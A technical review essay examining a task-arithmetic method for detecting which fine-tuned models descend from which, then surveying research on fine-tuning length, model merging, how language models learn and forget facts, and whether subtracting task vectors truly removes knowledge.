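### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 in the paper states that the identity must hold if the child model was fine-tuned from the parent, so a model that violates it can't be a descendant. Other models might satisfy the identity too, so confirming descent also requires showing that only descendants do.

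Most of the proof is an attempt to establish this converse by contradiction, starting from the assumption that some non-descendant satisfies the identity. According to the proof, the identity must fail because fine-tuning didn't produce the weight difference between this model and the parent, so the difference can't have weight disentanglement, the property that task arithmetic requires. Shang and colleagues call this property weight decoupling.

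The proof is circular. Disentanglement depends on how a vector changes a network's outputs, not on where the vector came from. In the linearised toy model, adding (−0.1, 0.2) left the output for a review unchanged, although no training run produced that vector. Fine-tuning one model from another also doesn't guarantee disentanglement, because ordinary fine-tuning achieves it only partly.

There is also an exact counterexample. Suppose someone presents the parent's own initial model as its child. Then θ_C = θ_0, and the evolution model is θ_0 + θ_P − θ_0 = θ_P, the parent itself. The identity becomes

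parent's knowledge = initial model's knowledge + parent's knowledge

which is true if the initial model knows nothing. But the initial model is the parent's ancestor, not its descendant.

If the initial model has any knowledge, this false child fails the test, but so does an exact copy of the parent. When θ_C = θ_P, the evolution model is the initial model, so the initial model's knowledge is again left over on one side of the identity.

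Shang and colleagues add that the argument also holds for realistic, nonlinear fine-tuning, because a true child's weight difference stays aligned with the parent's "knowledge direction", but they don't measure this alignment.

### What linearity implies

Much of the theory of task arithmetic relies on networks being roughly linear in their weights, so it is natural to ask whether linearity could justify the identity. In a linearised model, the output for any given input is a constant plus a weighted sum of the weights:

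f(θ) = a + b · θ

Write f(C) for the output at the child's weights, and likewise for the other models. Adding the outputs of the child and the evolution model gives

f(C) + f(Δ) = 2a + b · (θ_C + θ_0 + θ_P − θ_C) = 2a + b · (θ_0 + θ_P) = f(P) + f(0)

The child's weights cancel, so the relation holds for any θ_C, including the weights of a model unrelated to the parent. The relation also has an extra term, f(0), so it matches the claimed identity only if the initial model's output is zero.

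The two-weight toy model, whose real output is the product of its weights, shows both points. The parent has weights (1.0, 2.0) and started from (0.5, 0.5). The child is the review model, at (1.4, 1.9), and the stranger is an unrelated model at (3.0, −1.0). The linearised outputs use the approximation around the parent.

| Model | Weights | Linearised output | Real output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | (1.0, 2.0) | 2.0 | 2.00 |
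| Parent's initial weights | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Sum** | | **1.5** | **2.25** |
| Child | (1.4, 1.9) | 2.7 | 2.66 |
| Evolution model for the child | (0.1, 0.6) | −1.2 | 0.06 |
| **Sum** | | **1.5** | **2.72** |
| Stranger | (3.0, −1.0) | 3.0 | −3.00 |
| Evolution model for the stranger | (−1.5, 3.5) | −1.5 | −5.25 |
| **Sum** | | **1.5** | **−8.25** |

When the network is linearised, an unrelated model passes the test as easily as one fine-tuned from the original. The real outputs do separate the two, with an error of 0.47 for the fine-tuned model and 10.5 for the unrelated one, so anything that distinguishes fine-tuned models must come from the nonlinear part of the network.

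For a smooth network and a short task vector, the error is approximately

(∇f(P) − ∇f(0)) · τ

where ∇f is the gradient of the output at the parent or at the initial weights. The error shrinks to zero as τ gets shorter, whatever produced τ. A model can satisfy the relation just by being close to the parent. A checkpoint saved shortly before the end of the parent's own training would do so, although it is an ancestor.

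Experiments on related models suggest that the relation extends well beyond parents and children. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) averaged the weights of pairs of models fine-tuned from one checkpoint on different tasks. At each layer, the averaged model's features were close to the average of the two models' features. In the parallelogram, the midpoint between the child (C) and the evolution model (Δ) is also the midpoint between the parent (P) and its initial weights (0). If averaging works this way for both pairs, then f(C) + f(Δ) ≈ f(P) + f(0) for features as well as outputs.

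That study compared sibling models, neither of which came from the other. Its finding doesn't strictly cover the evolution model, which was edited rather than fine-tuned. But the finding makes it quite likely that siblings would satisfy the relation about as well as real children.

An earlier ancestry test has the same problem when the network is exactly linear. *Neural Lineage* (Yu and Wang, 2024) linearises the network around each candidate parent, uses that approximation to predict the child's outputs, and chooses the candidate whose predictions best match the real outputs. In an exactly linear network, every candidate would predict the child perfectly. In real networks, the predictions are better over short distances, which favours the true parent. Predicting the child's outputs raised accuracy by only 3.17 percentage points on average over comparing each candidate with the child directly.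 For ResNet-18, a common image classifier, accuracy fell when fine-tuning used higher learning rates or more updates, both of which usually move the child further from its parent.

### The trained correction

Shang and colleagues concede that the evolution model "only approximates the model's optimization trajectory" and doesn't perfectly represent the changed knowledge. They also note that the evolution model reflects the child's fine-tuning data, whereas the probes come from data like the parent's. To address these problems, they train a fusion network, a single layer that combines the vectors of the child and the evolution model. The examiner's score is the cosine similarity between this combined vector and the parent's vector.

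The encoder and the fusion network are trained together on known cases. True parent–child pairs are the positive examples, and pairs without a direct parent–child link are the negative ones. Training aims to score positive pairs at least 0.2 higher than negative pairs. The printed loss formula has the two scores reversed, so minimising it would lower the scores of true pairs. The results show that this is an error in the write-up.

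The original identity was that two kinds of knowledge add up to a third. Training a fusion network replaces it with the much weaker claim that some function of the child and the evolution model resembles the parent more closely for true pairs than for other pairs. That could be true for many reasons. If the models are unrelated, for instance, the evolution model is the parent's initial weights minus a very large vector, and it probably behaves like a badly damaged network. The fusion network could learn to use this damage to identify unrelated models, without detecting anything about their knowledge.

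### Detection rates

Shang and colleagues built more than 500 ResNet-18 models in families of up to four generations, as well as families of MobileNet-V2, a smaller image classifier. They also tested variants of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and language models from Hugging Face. The main test was to tell descendants within three generations from unrelated models. They compared their method with *Neural Phylogeny*, an earlier method that looks for parent–child pairs in a collection of networks:

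| Model family | Descendants detected | Unrelated models wrongly accepted | *Neural Phylogeny*: detected | *Neural Phylogeny*: wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 42–60% | 7–21% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 63–73% | 11–17% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 100% | 2% | 91–94% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 | 97% | 2% | 80% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 | 99% | 1% | 79% | 21% |

Yu and Wang's method came closer on the classifiers, detecting 94% to 100% of descendants and wrongly accepting 2% to 13% of unrelated models. It was also at a disadvantage, because it normally uses the fine-tuning data and Shang and colleagues gave it the parent's training data instead. They reasoned that a thief wouldn't hand over the fine-tuning data.

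The harder test was to tell a model's true parent from other candidates, including more distant relatives. The probability that a randomly chosen true pair scored higher than a randomly chosen false one was 0.999 for ResNet-18, 0.990 for Stable Diffusion, 0.977 for Llama and 0.952 for MobileNet-V2.

These results are strong enough to make the method promising as a detector even if its theory is wrong. The detection rates of 98% to 99% reported in a further test on four other families of language models deserve caution, though, because that test used only 20 models in total. Rates that precise require at least about 40 true pairs per family, so the test must have counted the same models repeatedly.

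The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, the distance between the two models' weights. In a tree of 21 models, Horwitz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between this distance and the number of fine-tuning steps separating two models. Distance can't show which model came first, so they added a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain. This measure tends to rise during pre-training and fall during fine-tuning.

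An examiner who only needs to know whether two models share an origin can use the tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). Under certain assumptions about the models' architecture and training, these give exact p-values for the hypothesis that the two models started from independent random weights. The tests still work after one of the models has been fine-tuned at length. A positive result doesn't identify the parent, since two models fine-tuned from the same base also share an origin, but a p-value has a clear meaning, unlike a similarity score of 0.7.

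### Why the score falls with each generation

In the ResNet-18 families, scores peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents. Across the model families, unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. Shang and colleagues say scores decline with each generation because each round of fine-tuning leaves the descendant with less of the ancestor's knowledge, and because the mismatch between the edit and the true training path accumulates.

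The second explanation can't be right as stated, because the evolution model doesn't depend on the path. However, the nonlinear error in the relation between the four models tends to grow as the total task vector gets longer, and would do so even if every fine-tuning run followed a straight line.

Loss of shared knowledge is more plausible, but one of Shang and colleagues' experiments suggests that it isn't the main cause. They fine-tuned classifiers repeatedly, either on further classes from the parent's dataset or on images of dogs. The scores fell by about the same amount in both cases, although we would expect the parent's knowledge to survive better when the new images resemble the old ones. They conclude that the number of rounds matters more than the change of subject, which fits an explanation based on distance at least as well as one based on knowledge.

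The fusion network's training probably also causes some of the drop. Its negative examples were pairs without a direct parent–child link, which describes grandparent pairs too. If the training examples included grandparent pairs, the network learned to give them low scores. This could account for much of the gap between parents and grandparents, but it doesn't obviously explain why great-grandparents score even lower. In the Stable Diffusion family, there was no clear gap between grandparents and great-grandparents.

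Yu and Wang's results show that evidence of ancestry can last much longer. Using one of their similarity measures, they picked the right ResNet-18 ancestor from seven candidates in 98.9% of cases for children and 96.8% for great-grandchildren. This doesn't contradict the decline in scores, because accuracy at picking an ancestor can stay high while similarity falls. But it suggests that a score of 0.4 reflects how the scoring system was trained as much as what a descendant has lost.

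One experiment could separate the effect of distance from the effect of the number of generations. Researchers would fine-tune a parent once, but long enough for the child to end up as far from it as a typical grandchild. If the child scored about 0.55, distance would be the better explanation.

### Removing the evolution model

An appendix reports what happened when Shang and colleagues took out parts of the method, using only the MobileNet-V2 family:

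| Version | True pairs detected |
|---|---|
| Full method | 99% |
| Simple averaging instead of the encoder | 91% |
| No evolution model | 66% |
| Plain sum instead of the fusion network | 43% |

Detection fell by a third without the evolution model, so the method uses information in that model's vector. This is the paper's best evidence that the edited model is worth building.

Removing the evolution model gives weaker evidence that the useful information is about knowledge, because it also removes any direct signal of how far apart the two models' weights are. No other input depends directly on the difference between those weights. A better control would replace the evolution model with the initial weights plus a random vector of the same norm as τ, or just give the fusion network that norm in its place. If detection stayed near 99%, the evolution model would be a complicated measure of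 distance.

The table also omits the false alarm rate. A pair is detected when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, so removing a component could reduce detections by lowering all the scores, without making true pairs harder to tell from false ones.

The last row tests the identity more directly by adding the child's vector to the evolution model's and comparing the sum with the parent's. This version did worst, even worse than the one without the evolution model. The comparison may be somewhat unfair if the encoder had learned to work with the fusion network, and the paper doesn't say whether the encoder was retrained. Still, if knowledge added up this way, the sum should have been a strong starting point, with little for the fusion network to correct.

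### Substitutes in the language-model tests

Meta has not released the random weights from which it trained Llama-3.1-8B, so Shang and colleagues used the finished Llama-3.1-8B as the "initial" model. The parents were models that other people had fine-tuned from it, and the children were further fine-tuned versions of those parents.

Using Llama-3.1-8B in place of random weights is sensible in practice, because subtracting a task vector from random weights would almost certainly produce a model that writes gibberish, whereas subtracting it from Llama-3.1-8B can leave a model that answers questions. But Llama-3.1-8B already contains a great deal of knowledge, which makes the identity much less plausible.

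Suppose Llama-3.1-8B answers 70 of 100 probe questions correctly, the parent 72 and the child 71. If the scores followed the linear relation, the evolution model would answer 71. The child and the evolution model would then have 142 correct answers between them, nearly twice the parent's score. The fusion network can learn to remove the surplus, but the evolution model's correct answers are mostly to questions that Llama-3.1-8B also answers correctly, so they don't identify what the child lost in fine-tuning.

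The language-model tests also had no true grandparents. Shang and colleagues used siblings instead, reasoning that two rounds of fine-tuning separate both kinds of pair. The substitution is fair in terms of distance, because siblings are as far apart as a grandparent and grandchild when the two task vectors are perpendicular and equal in length. But neither sibling descends from the other, and according to the proof of Theorem 1, non-descendants can't satisfy the identity even approximately. Substituting siblings therefore makes sense only if the score measures how closely two models are related, whether or not one was fine-tuned from the other.

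### Reconstructing a family tree without edited models

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) looks for the effects of fine-tuning in the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. The method doesn't need the weights or construct any edited models. Training on an example makes a model assign a higher probability to the right answer, and a model fine-tuned from it should inherit some of that increase.

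For each pair of models and each possible fine-tuning task, they measure how much the average log-probability per token rises from the candidate parent to the candidate child. A true child should show a large rise on one task, the one it was trained on, and little change on the others. The score for the pair is

largest rise − the larger of (second-largest rise, size of the lowest change)

Suppose a model learned maths and then translation. Compared with its true parent, the maths model, it might gain 0.5 on translation and nothing elsewhere, for a score of 0.5. Compared with the original base model, it might gain 0.5 on translation and 0.4 on maths, for a score of only 0.1. Compared with a sibling that learned maths and then summarising, it might gain 0.5 on translation but lose 0.3 on summarising, for a score of 0.2. A method called TRACE-Edge calculates this score for every ordered pair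 of models and finds the family tree with the highest total.

A second method, TRACE-Set, estimates which tasks each model has learned since the base model. For each model, it then looks for a parent that has learned all but one of that model's tasks.

Ogawa and colleagues tested both on 25 trees, mostly with seven models each, which they built by LoRA fine-tuning from Llama and Qwen base models. The examiner knows the base model at the root of the tree and the full list of possible tasks, and has access to every model in the tree. The table gives the share of models matched to the right parent, first when the probes were the actual training examples and then when they were new examples of the same tasks:

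| Method | Training examples | Held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Assume every model came directly from the root | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Link models with similar outputs | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| TRACE-Set | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74.0% | 55.8% |

With held-out examples, most of the advantage over comparing outputs disappeared. On the trees built from the eight-billion-weight Llama, TRACE-Edge matched only 23% of models, worse than assuming they all came directly from the root. Ogawa and colleagues also built one tree with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. On that tree, TRACE-Edge scored 100% with training examples but 50% with held-out ones, while linking similar outputs scored 87%.

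The drop came mainly from tasks learned by earlier generations. Descendants assigned higher probabilities than the root did on an ancestor's task in 22 of 24 cases with training examples, but in only 11 of 24 with held-out examples. On their own most recent task, 25 of 32 models still showed a rise with held-out examples. Ogawa and colleagues conclude that their measure captures a close fit to particular examples rather than competence at the task. This makes it harder for outsiders to identify what a model inherited from its parent, because the inherited traces are clearest on the exact texts that outsiders are least likely to have.

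Shang and colleagues' method was much less sensitive to the choice of probes. Detection remained largely stable when they replaced the language-model prompts with questions from five other datasets, including maths and programming. They attribute this to the models' broad pre-training. We would also expect it if the score mainly reflects the distance between the models' weights, which doesn't depend on the questions. In Ogawa and colleagues' trees, an examiner with access to the weights could recover every parent–child link from distance alone, but not which model in each pair was the parent.

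## Training length and facts: what late fine-tuning adds and merging loses

Fine-tuning teaches a model some things that apply to many inputs, such as the format of an answer, and others that apply to very few, such as the label of one unusual photograph. Many of the traces that Ogawa and colleagues used to identify a model's ancestors were of the second kind, since they faded on new examples of the same task. Experiments that vary the length of fine-tuning suggest that models learn much of what applies to few inputs late in a run, and that merging tends to lose it.

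### One epoch or many

In tests on seven image-classification tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that merging after one epoch works about as well as merging at convergence. An earlier paper by the same group, *ATM* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2024), reported that the one-epoch merge was better.

An epoch is an awkward unit for this comparison because its length depends on the size of the dataset. With batches of 128, an epoch is about 470 updates for a dataset of 60,000 images but about 30 for one of 4,000. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) points out that one epoch can therefore be too much training for one task and too little for another.

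Alternating tuning and merging (ATM) fine-tunes the current model separately on every task, adds the average of the resulting task vectors to the model, and repeats. Federated learning uses the same cycle, with devices in place of tasks. With ten epochs of training per task, ten rounds of one epoch each reached an average accuracy of 89%, which the 2024 paper describes as 21% better than merging once after ten epochs.

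Some of that gap may come from a weak baseline. The single merges averaged the task vectors without tuning λ. With seven tasks, averaging sets λ to 1/7, or about 0.14, whereas Ilharco and colleagues often got their best results with λ between 0.3 and 0.5.

ATM lowers the plain average of the tasks' losses, which does not always lower the loss on the pooled examples. The paper's condition for when it does is not sufficient as printed. Suppose the loss falls by 1.0 on a task with 1,000 examples and rises by 0.1 on a task with 100,000. The plain average falls by 0.45, which meets the condition, but the pooled loss rises by about 0.09.

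### Longer training, worse merges

Horoi and colleagues varied training length much more finely, from 2 updates to 2,048. They fine-tuned a small CLIP model on the eight image tasks from the 2022 experiments and T5-Base on seven language tasks, then merged models that had trained for the same number of updates. These are some of the average accuracies after merging:

| Models | Merging method | Best accuracy (updates) | Accuracy at 2,048 updates |
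|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, full fine-tuning | Plain average | 65.9% (2,048) | 65.9% |
| CLIP, full fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | 72.7% (256) | 69.8% |
| CLIP, full fine-tuning | TIES | 75.8% (256) | 73.8% |
| CLIP, LoRA | Plain average | 65.4% (128) | 60.3% |
| CLIP, LoRA | Task arithmetic | 67.0% (128) | 61.1% |
| CLIP, LoRA | TIES | 66.9% (128) | 50.7% |
| T5, full fine-tuning | Plain average | 65.2% (1,024) | 65.0% |
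| T5, full fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | 73.7% (256) | 70.1% |
| T5, full fine-tuning | TIES | 75.7% (256) | 72.2% |

The single-task models kept improving while most of the merges got worse. Between 256 and 2,048 updates of full fine-tuning, the single-task models' average accuracy rose from 88.4% to 90.0% for CLIP and from 78.2% to 81.9% for T5. Merges of larger T5 models, with up to three billion weights, also peaked partway through training. The choice of merging method matters too. Three newer methods that rework the main directions of each weight matrix lost only 0.6 to 1.2 points on CLIP.

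λ was tuned for task arithmetic, so if the extra training had only made every task vector longer by the same factor, a smaller λ would have cancelled the effect. The loss must therefore come from changes in the vectors' directions or relative lengths.

Choosing when to stop training for each task separately worked at least as well as training every task for the best common length. For T5, Horoi and colleagues checked accuracy on held-out examples every 100 updates, stopped after five checks without improvement, and kept the best checkpoint. The runs averaged 485 updates, but their length varied widely between tasks. Task arithmetic on these checkpoints reached 75.0% accuracy, compared with 73.7% for the best common length. The single-task models were as accurate as those trained for 2,048 updates.

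Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) reached a different conclusion about TIES in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, a workshop paper from Amazon. They fine-tuned three Qwen 3.5 models, with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights, on maths, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety. For each model and subject, they defined T* as the number of updates at which the loss on held-out examples was lowest, and saved checkpoints from a quarter of T* to five times T*.

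Simple averaging worked best before T* and lost 14 to 23 points by 5T*. TIES peaked well after T*, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than at T*. A variant that randomly drops some of the weight changes before applying TIES stayed fairly stable and did slightly better with longer training. Task arithmetic fell in between, and on maths it did best at a quarter of T*.

The safety results were less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. With the largest model, TIES merges refused 53.5% of harmful requests at T* and 68.5% at 3T*. With the middle-sized model, the rate fell from 36.0% at T* to 16.5% at 3T*, although the paper states that TIES benefits from longer training here too.

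Both studies found that long LoRA training hurts plain averaging, but their results for TIES, the method it hurt most in the earlier study, differ sharply. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that their LoRA matrices had rank 16 instead of 8, and that Horoi and colleagues had found smaller losses at higher ranks. The higher rank could explain a smaller loss, but it doesn't obviously explain a gain. They also mention their constant learning rate, but the T5 models in the earlier study were trained with one too, and TIES still lost 9.9 points with LoRA.

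Another possible reason is that the studies measure length differently. A language model's loss on held-out text can start to rise while its answers are still improving, so 3T* may be a shorter run than it sounds. Kozodoi and colleagues hypothesize that TIES filters out the noise that long training adds while keeping what each model learned about its own subject. They used only one model family and one training recipe. For now, the best training length for a merge seems to depend on the method and the models, and the checkpoint with the best single-task score is not a reliable choice.

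### What the late updates teach

To find out what models learn late in fine-tuning, Horoi and colleagues ranked the training images by difficulty. They scored each image by the length of the vector difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. For an image in the first of three classes, a prediction of 90%, 5% and 5% scores 0.12, and a prediction of 20%, 70% and 10% scores 1.07. They averaged each image's score over ten models after 32 updates and sorted the images into ten equal groups.

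The models learned the easy images almost at once. After the first 100 updates, the hardest tenth of the images accounted for more than half of the total loss, so they strongly influenced the rest of the run. Between 256 and 2,048 updates, accuracy rose by about four points on the training images but only 1.6 on new ones.

A high loss doesn't prove that a model memorises an image, so the authors ran a more direct test. For each dataset, they trained 40 models, leaving a different random selection of easy, middling and hard images out of each run. The memorisation score of an image is

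average confidence in the right class when the image was in training − average confidence when it was not

A score near 0 means the model classifies the image just as well when trained only on the other images. Easy images never scored above 0.01, and images of medium difficulty stayed at about 0.05. For hard images, the score rose from 0.21 after 256 updates to 0.45 after 2,048. Because each model's training images were chosen at random, this is strong evidence that late training adds knowledge of particular hard examples.

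The evidence that merging loses this knowledge is good but less direct. Horoi and colleagues collected the training images that a single-task model classified correctly and the merged model got wrong. More than half came from the hardest 30% of images. That share would be about 30% if difficulty made no difference, so merging disproportionately affects hard images. But the paper's claim that they are "overwhelmingly forgotten" is too strong, since a large minority of the losses were easier images.

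Hard images are also likely to sit close to the boundary between two classes, where almost any change to the weights could flip the answer. Moving each single-task model by a random vector of the same length would show how much of the forgetting is due to this fragility. In the paper's experiments, task vectors from longer runs did conflict more, for instance by pushing the same weight in opposite directions more often. This fits the paper's explanation that late updates interfere with one another, but it doesn't link a particular forgotten image to a particular conflict.

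In their experiments, leaving the hardest 1% to 10% of images out of training made the merges worse. This complicates the explanation, because leaving them out should have helped if memorising them were purely harmful. They conclude that good merges need some memorisation. Removing the hard images only after update 256 would be a better test, because the models could still learn from them early on.

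These results imply that a merged model is a biased test of what its component models know. A merge is most likely to fail on items that a model had to learn one at a time, so its wrong answer is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model never learned the right one. The experiments used images, and facts may behave differently. But a model has to learn isolated facts one at a time too, as it does the hard images. It can't work out a person's birthplace from the birthplaces of unrelated people, so it has to learn it from text about that person.

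### New facts and old ones

Fine-tuning a language model on new facts can make it forget old ones. Gekhman and colleagues studied this in 2024 by separating facts a model already knew from facts it did not. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues rebuilt that experiment with a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion weights in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly under many different prompts, and as unknown if it never answered correctly. They fine-tuned the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and set aside other known facts for testing.

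In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question-and-answer format, reaching almost perfect accuracy on the known training facts and 93% on known facts held out of training. As it then learned the unknown facts, accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 points. This drop did not occur when the training data contained only known facts, so the new facts caused it, rather than fine-tuning itself.

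The authors also trained only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers, which process each position in a text separately:

| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts in training | Known facts set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

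Training only the attention layers taught the model the format but almost no new facts, and it did little damage to the facts it already knew. A single task vector can therefore combine changes that depend on different layers and that the model learned at different times.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found a different order of events in a smaller, artificial setting. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, employer and four other details. The models first learned which answers were common overall, then stopped improving for a while, then learned facts about particular people. The pause lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. During the pause, the models developed the attention patterns that let them connect a name to the right detail.

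When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred updates, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, and a simple network without attention behaved the same way. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly damages associations stored in the feed-forward layers.

In the Qwen experiment, by contrast, old facts disappeared as the model learned new ones. The difference may arise because the model already knew half of the Qwen training facts, whereas the main biography runs used only new people. Mixing biographies of the old people back into the data reduced the eventual loss of old facts.

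So an early checkpoint from a biography run could have lost many old facts and gained few new ones, and there may be no point on the straight line that is in the same state.

What a model forgets depends strongly on what the new facts look like. Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million facts, the realistic names lowered the model's score on the old facts by 39 points, while the codes never lowered it by more than 4. The researchers then tested names of intermediate realism, and the loss from 10,000 new facts rose steadily with the similarity between the model's representations of the new places and of real cities.

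They explain this with a simplified memory in which each place has a vector k, its key, and each country has an output vector u. A small training step on a new place with answer a changes the score of country y for an old place by

η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how similar the two places are to the model. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the two keys overlap. A random code has little overlap with Milan and barely disturbs it.

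The same simplified memory suggests why λ is a poor guide to when training changed a fact. Suppose Italy leads Greece by 1.0 in the scores for Milan, and the whole fine-tuning run shifts the difference by 1.6 in Greece's favour. If the keys stay fixed, an edited model's lead for Italy is 1.0 − 1.6λ, so its answer changes at λ = 0.625, whether the real run shifted the scores in its first epoch or its last. As λ rises, the order in which facts change depends on how strongly the finished update affects each one, and need not match the order in which training changed them.

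Distance between weights is also an unreliable guide to lost facts. With 10,000 realistic names, a penalty for moving away from an earlier snapshot's weights left the loss of old facts near 10 points, unless the penalty was strong enough to hinder new learning. Self-distillation, which penalises changes to the snapshot's output probabilities instead, was much more effective. In the main Qwen experiment, it reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new ones.

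### Knowing a fact and producing it

All of these experiments count a fact as known when the model gives the right answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* that this measure can be misleading. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on invented countries and capitals. For one copy, they wrote each fact only as a statement, such as "The capital of A is B". For the other, they also wrote each fact in four other forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

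The two copies correctly completed "The capital of X is" for 99.5% and 99.7% of the new facts tested. On the list entry "- Capital of X:", a form absent from both copies' training, the copy trained only on statements scored 0.0% and the other scored 97.7%. Continuing the last stage of training for four times as long left the statement-only copy's score at zero.

The failing copy still contained the facts. Jang and colleagues replaced its activations just before it answered a list entry with those from just before it answered a statement. This raised its score on list entries from 0.0% to 96.3%. Using activations from a statement about a different country raised the score to 95.1%, so the replacement activations could not have been supplying the answer. The reverse swap cut accuracy on statements from 99.7% to 2.3%.

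The way a model processes a fact during training also affects how it can retrieve the fact later. Researchers trained a model on the same statements used in ordinary training, but shifted the activations before each answer towards those for other forms of wording. They then tested the model without any shift, on a form they had not used to construct the shift. Accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after training with random shifts. The facts were short and artificial, and the researchers note that larger models, or ones trained to follow instructions, may depend less on wording.

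Editing a model with a task vector usually changes weights throughout the model, including those that store facts and those that help retrieve them. If the base model answers a question correctly and the edited model does not, the edit may have damaged the stored fact, its retrieval, or both. A newly correct answer is equally ambiguous, because the base model may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it for that wording. This is a problem for any method that infers changes in knowledge from an edited model's answers, as Shang and colleagues' ancestry test does.

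Asking for each fact in several ways would help distinguish a lost fact from a failure to retrieve it. If an edited model fails on questions but still completes the matching statements, the fact has survived. Transplanting activations from a successful question about a different fact is a stronger check, since a correct answer would have to come from the edited model's own weights. A wrong answer would be weaker evidence, because the transplant might not repair every kind of damage to retrieval.

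### Whether negation removes facts

In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) compared negated models with models that had never seen the unwanted data. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 Instruct and OLMo 2 on documents containing false claims about well-known subjects, then tried to reverse the damage by subtracting a task vector.

They obtained the vector in two ways. The usual way was to train the misinformed model further on the same documents and measure the change in its weights. The alternative was to go back to a checkpoint that had not yet seen the documents, train that on them, and use its change instead. The table gives accuracy on 1,051 questions about the affected subjects:

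| Model | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformed model | 44.3% | 37.6% |
| After subtracting a vector from the misinformed model | 44.5% | 38.5% |
| After subtracting a vector from a much earlier checkpoint | 59.4% | 45.7% |
| After subtracting a vector from the checkpoint just before the false claims | 64.0% | 47.8% |
| Model that never saw the false claims | 64.8% | 49.8% |

Ordinary negation restored almost none of the lost accuracy. The best result came from using the checkpoint just before the false claims, but that checkpoint is the starting model itself. Training it on the same documents largely repeats the run that lowered accuracy, so subtracting the resulting change at full strength should nearly restore the starting model. The much earlier checkpoints are a harder test because they differ from the starting model, and using them still recovered about two thirds to three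 quarters of the lost accuracy.

Rezaei and colleagues also trained models on invented facts about 200 fictional authors, then tried to make them forget 20 of those authors. After ordinary negation, Llama avoided the invented answer to 80% of the questions about those 20, but this did not necessarily mean it had returned to its earlier state. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found Llama's reply closest to that of a model that had never studied the authors in only 27% of cases. Using earlier checkpoints raised this share, but it stayed below half. Ordinary negation also lowered Llama's score on the other authors from 100% to 51%.

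A third experiment, on whole books, gives some direct evidence of suppression. After negation, OLMo 2 reproduced the unwanted books less exactly than a model that had never trained on them. But the edited model still showed a clear sign of having trained on them. On a test that estimates whether a text was in a model's training data, it scored 0.92 for those books, compared with 1.00 for the unedited model and 0.45 for the model trained without them.

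Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, looked for facts that survive in a model that no longer states them. They tested negation and five other methods on three language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Negation lowered accuracy on direct questions by 59% to 69% of its original value. Accuracy fell by only 26% to 35% on questions that could be answered by ruling out the alternatives, which means that much of the knowledge could still be reached indirectly.

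Qian and colleagues then tried three ways of recovering the answers that negation had apparently removed, without supplying new information. Between 13% and 67% of the answers returned, depending on the model, question type and method. The highest rates came from a method that alters the weights again and may undo part of the edit, so those rates don't show that the edited weights still held the facts. The two methods that left the weights alone recovered 13% to 44%, which is better evidence that negation had only suppressed the facts. The study had no models that had never learned these facts, so it is unclear how many of the answers such models would have guessed.

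Some answers did not return under any of the methods, and negation may have destroyed those facts or only hidden them more thoroughly. But a model's failure to give an answer after negation is not enough to show that the fact was removed. The failure to restore overwritten facts matters at least as much for the knowledge claim, because using subtraction to show what fine-tuning erased would have missed nearly all of what these models had lost.

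### Testing intermediate facts

Rezaei and colleagues compared real checkpoints with one another as sources for an edit. But to test whether pseudo-checkpoints reproduce the same facts as real ones, researchers could repeat the Qwen experiment with invented facts in place of the unknown ones and save checkpoints throughout the run. They would then test the saved checkpoints and edited models at closely spaced values of λ on the same questions.

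Models with equal scores can get different facts right, so the researchers should compare the models fact by fact and check whether they lose the old facts in the same order. If a checkpoint and an edited model each reproduce 50 of 100 invented facts, about 25 would overlap by chance even if the two sets were unrelated.

Two models fine-tuned on the same data in different orders will not learn exactly the same facts at the same time, so the experiment needs a second fine-tuning run as a baseline. If checkpoints from the two runs share 35 of their 50 facts, an edited model that shares 35 with the first run is as close to it as the second run is.

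Tests should cover each fact with several forms of question, including some absent from training, because an edited model might agree with a checkpoint on familiar wording but differ on all other wording.
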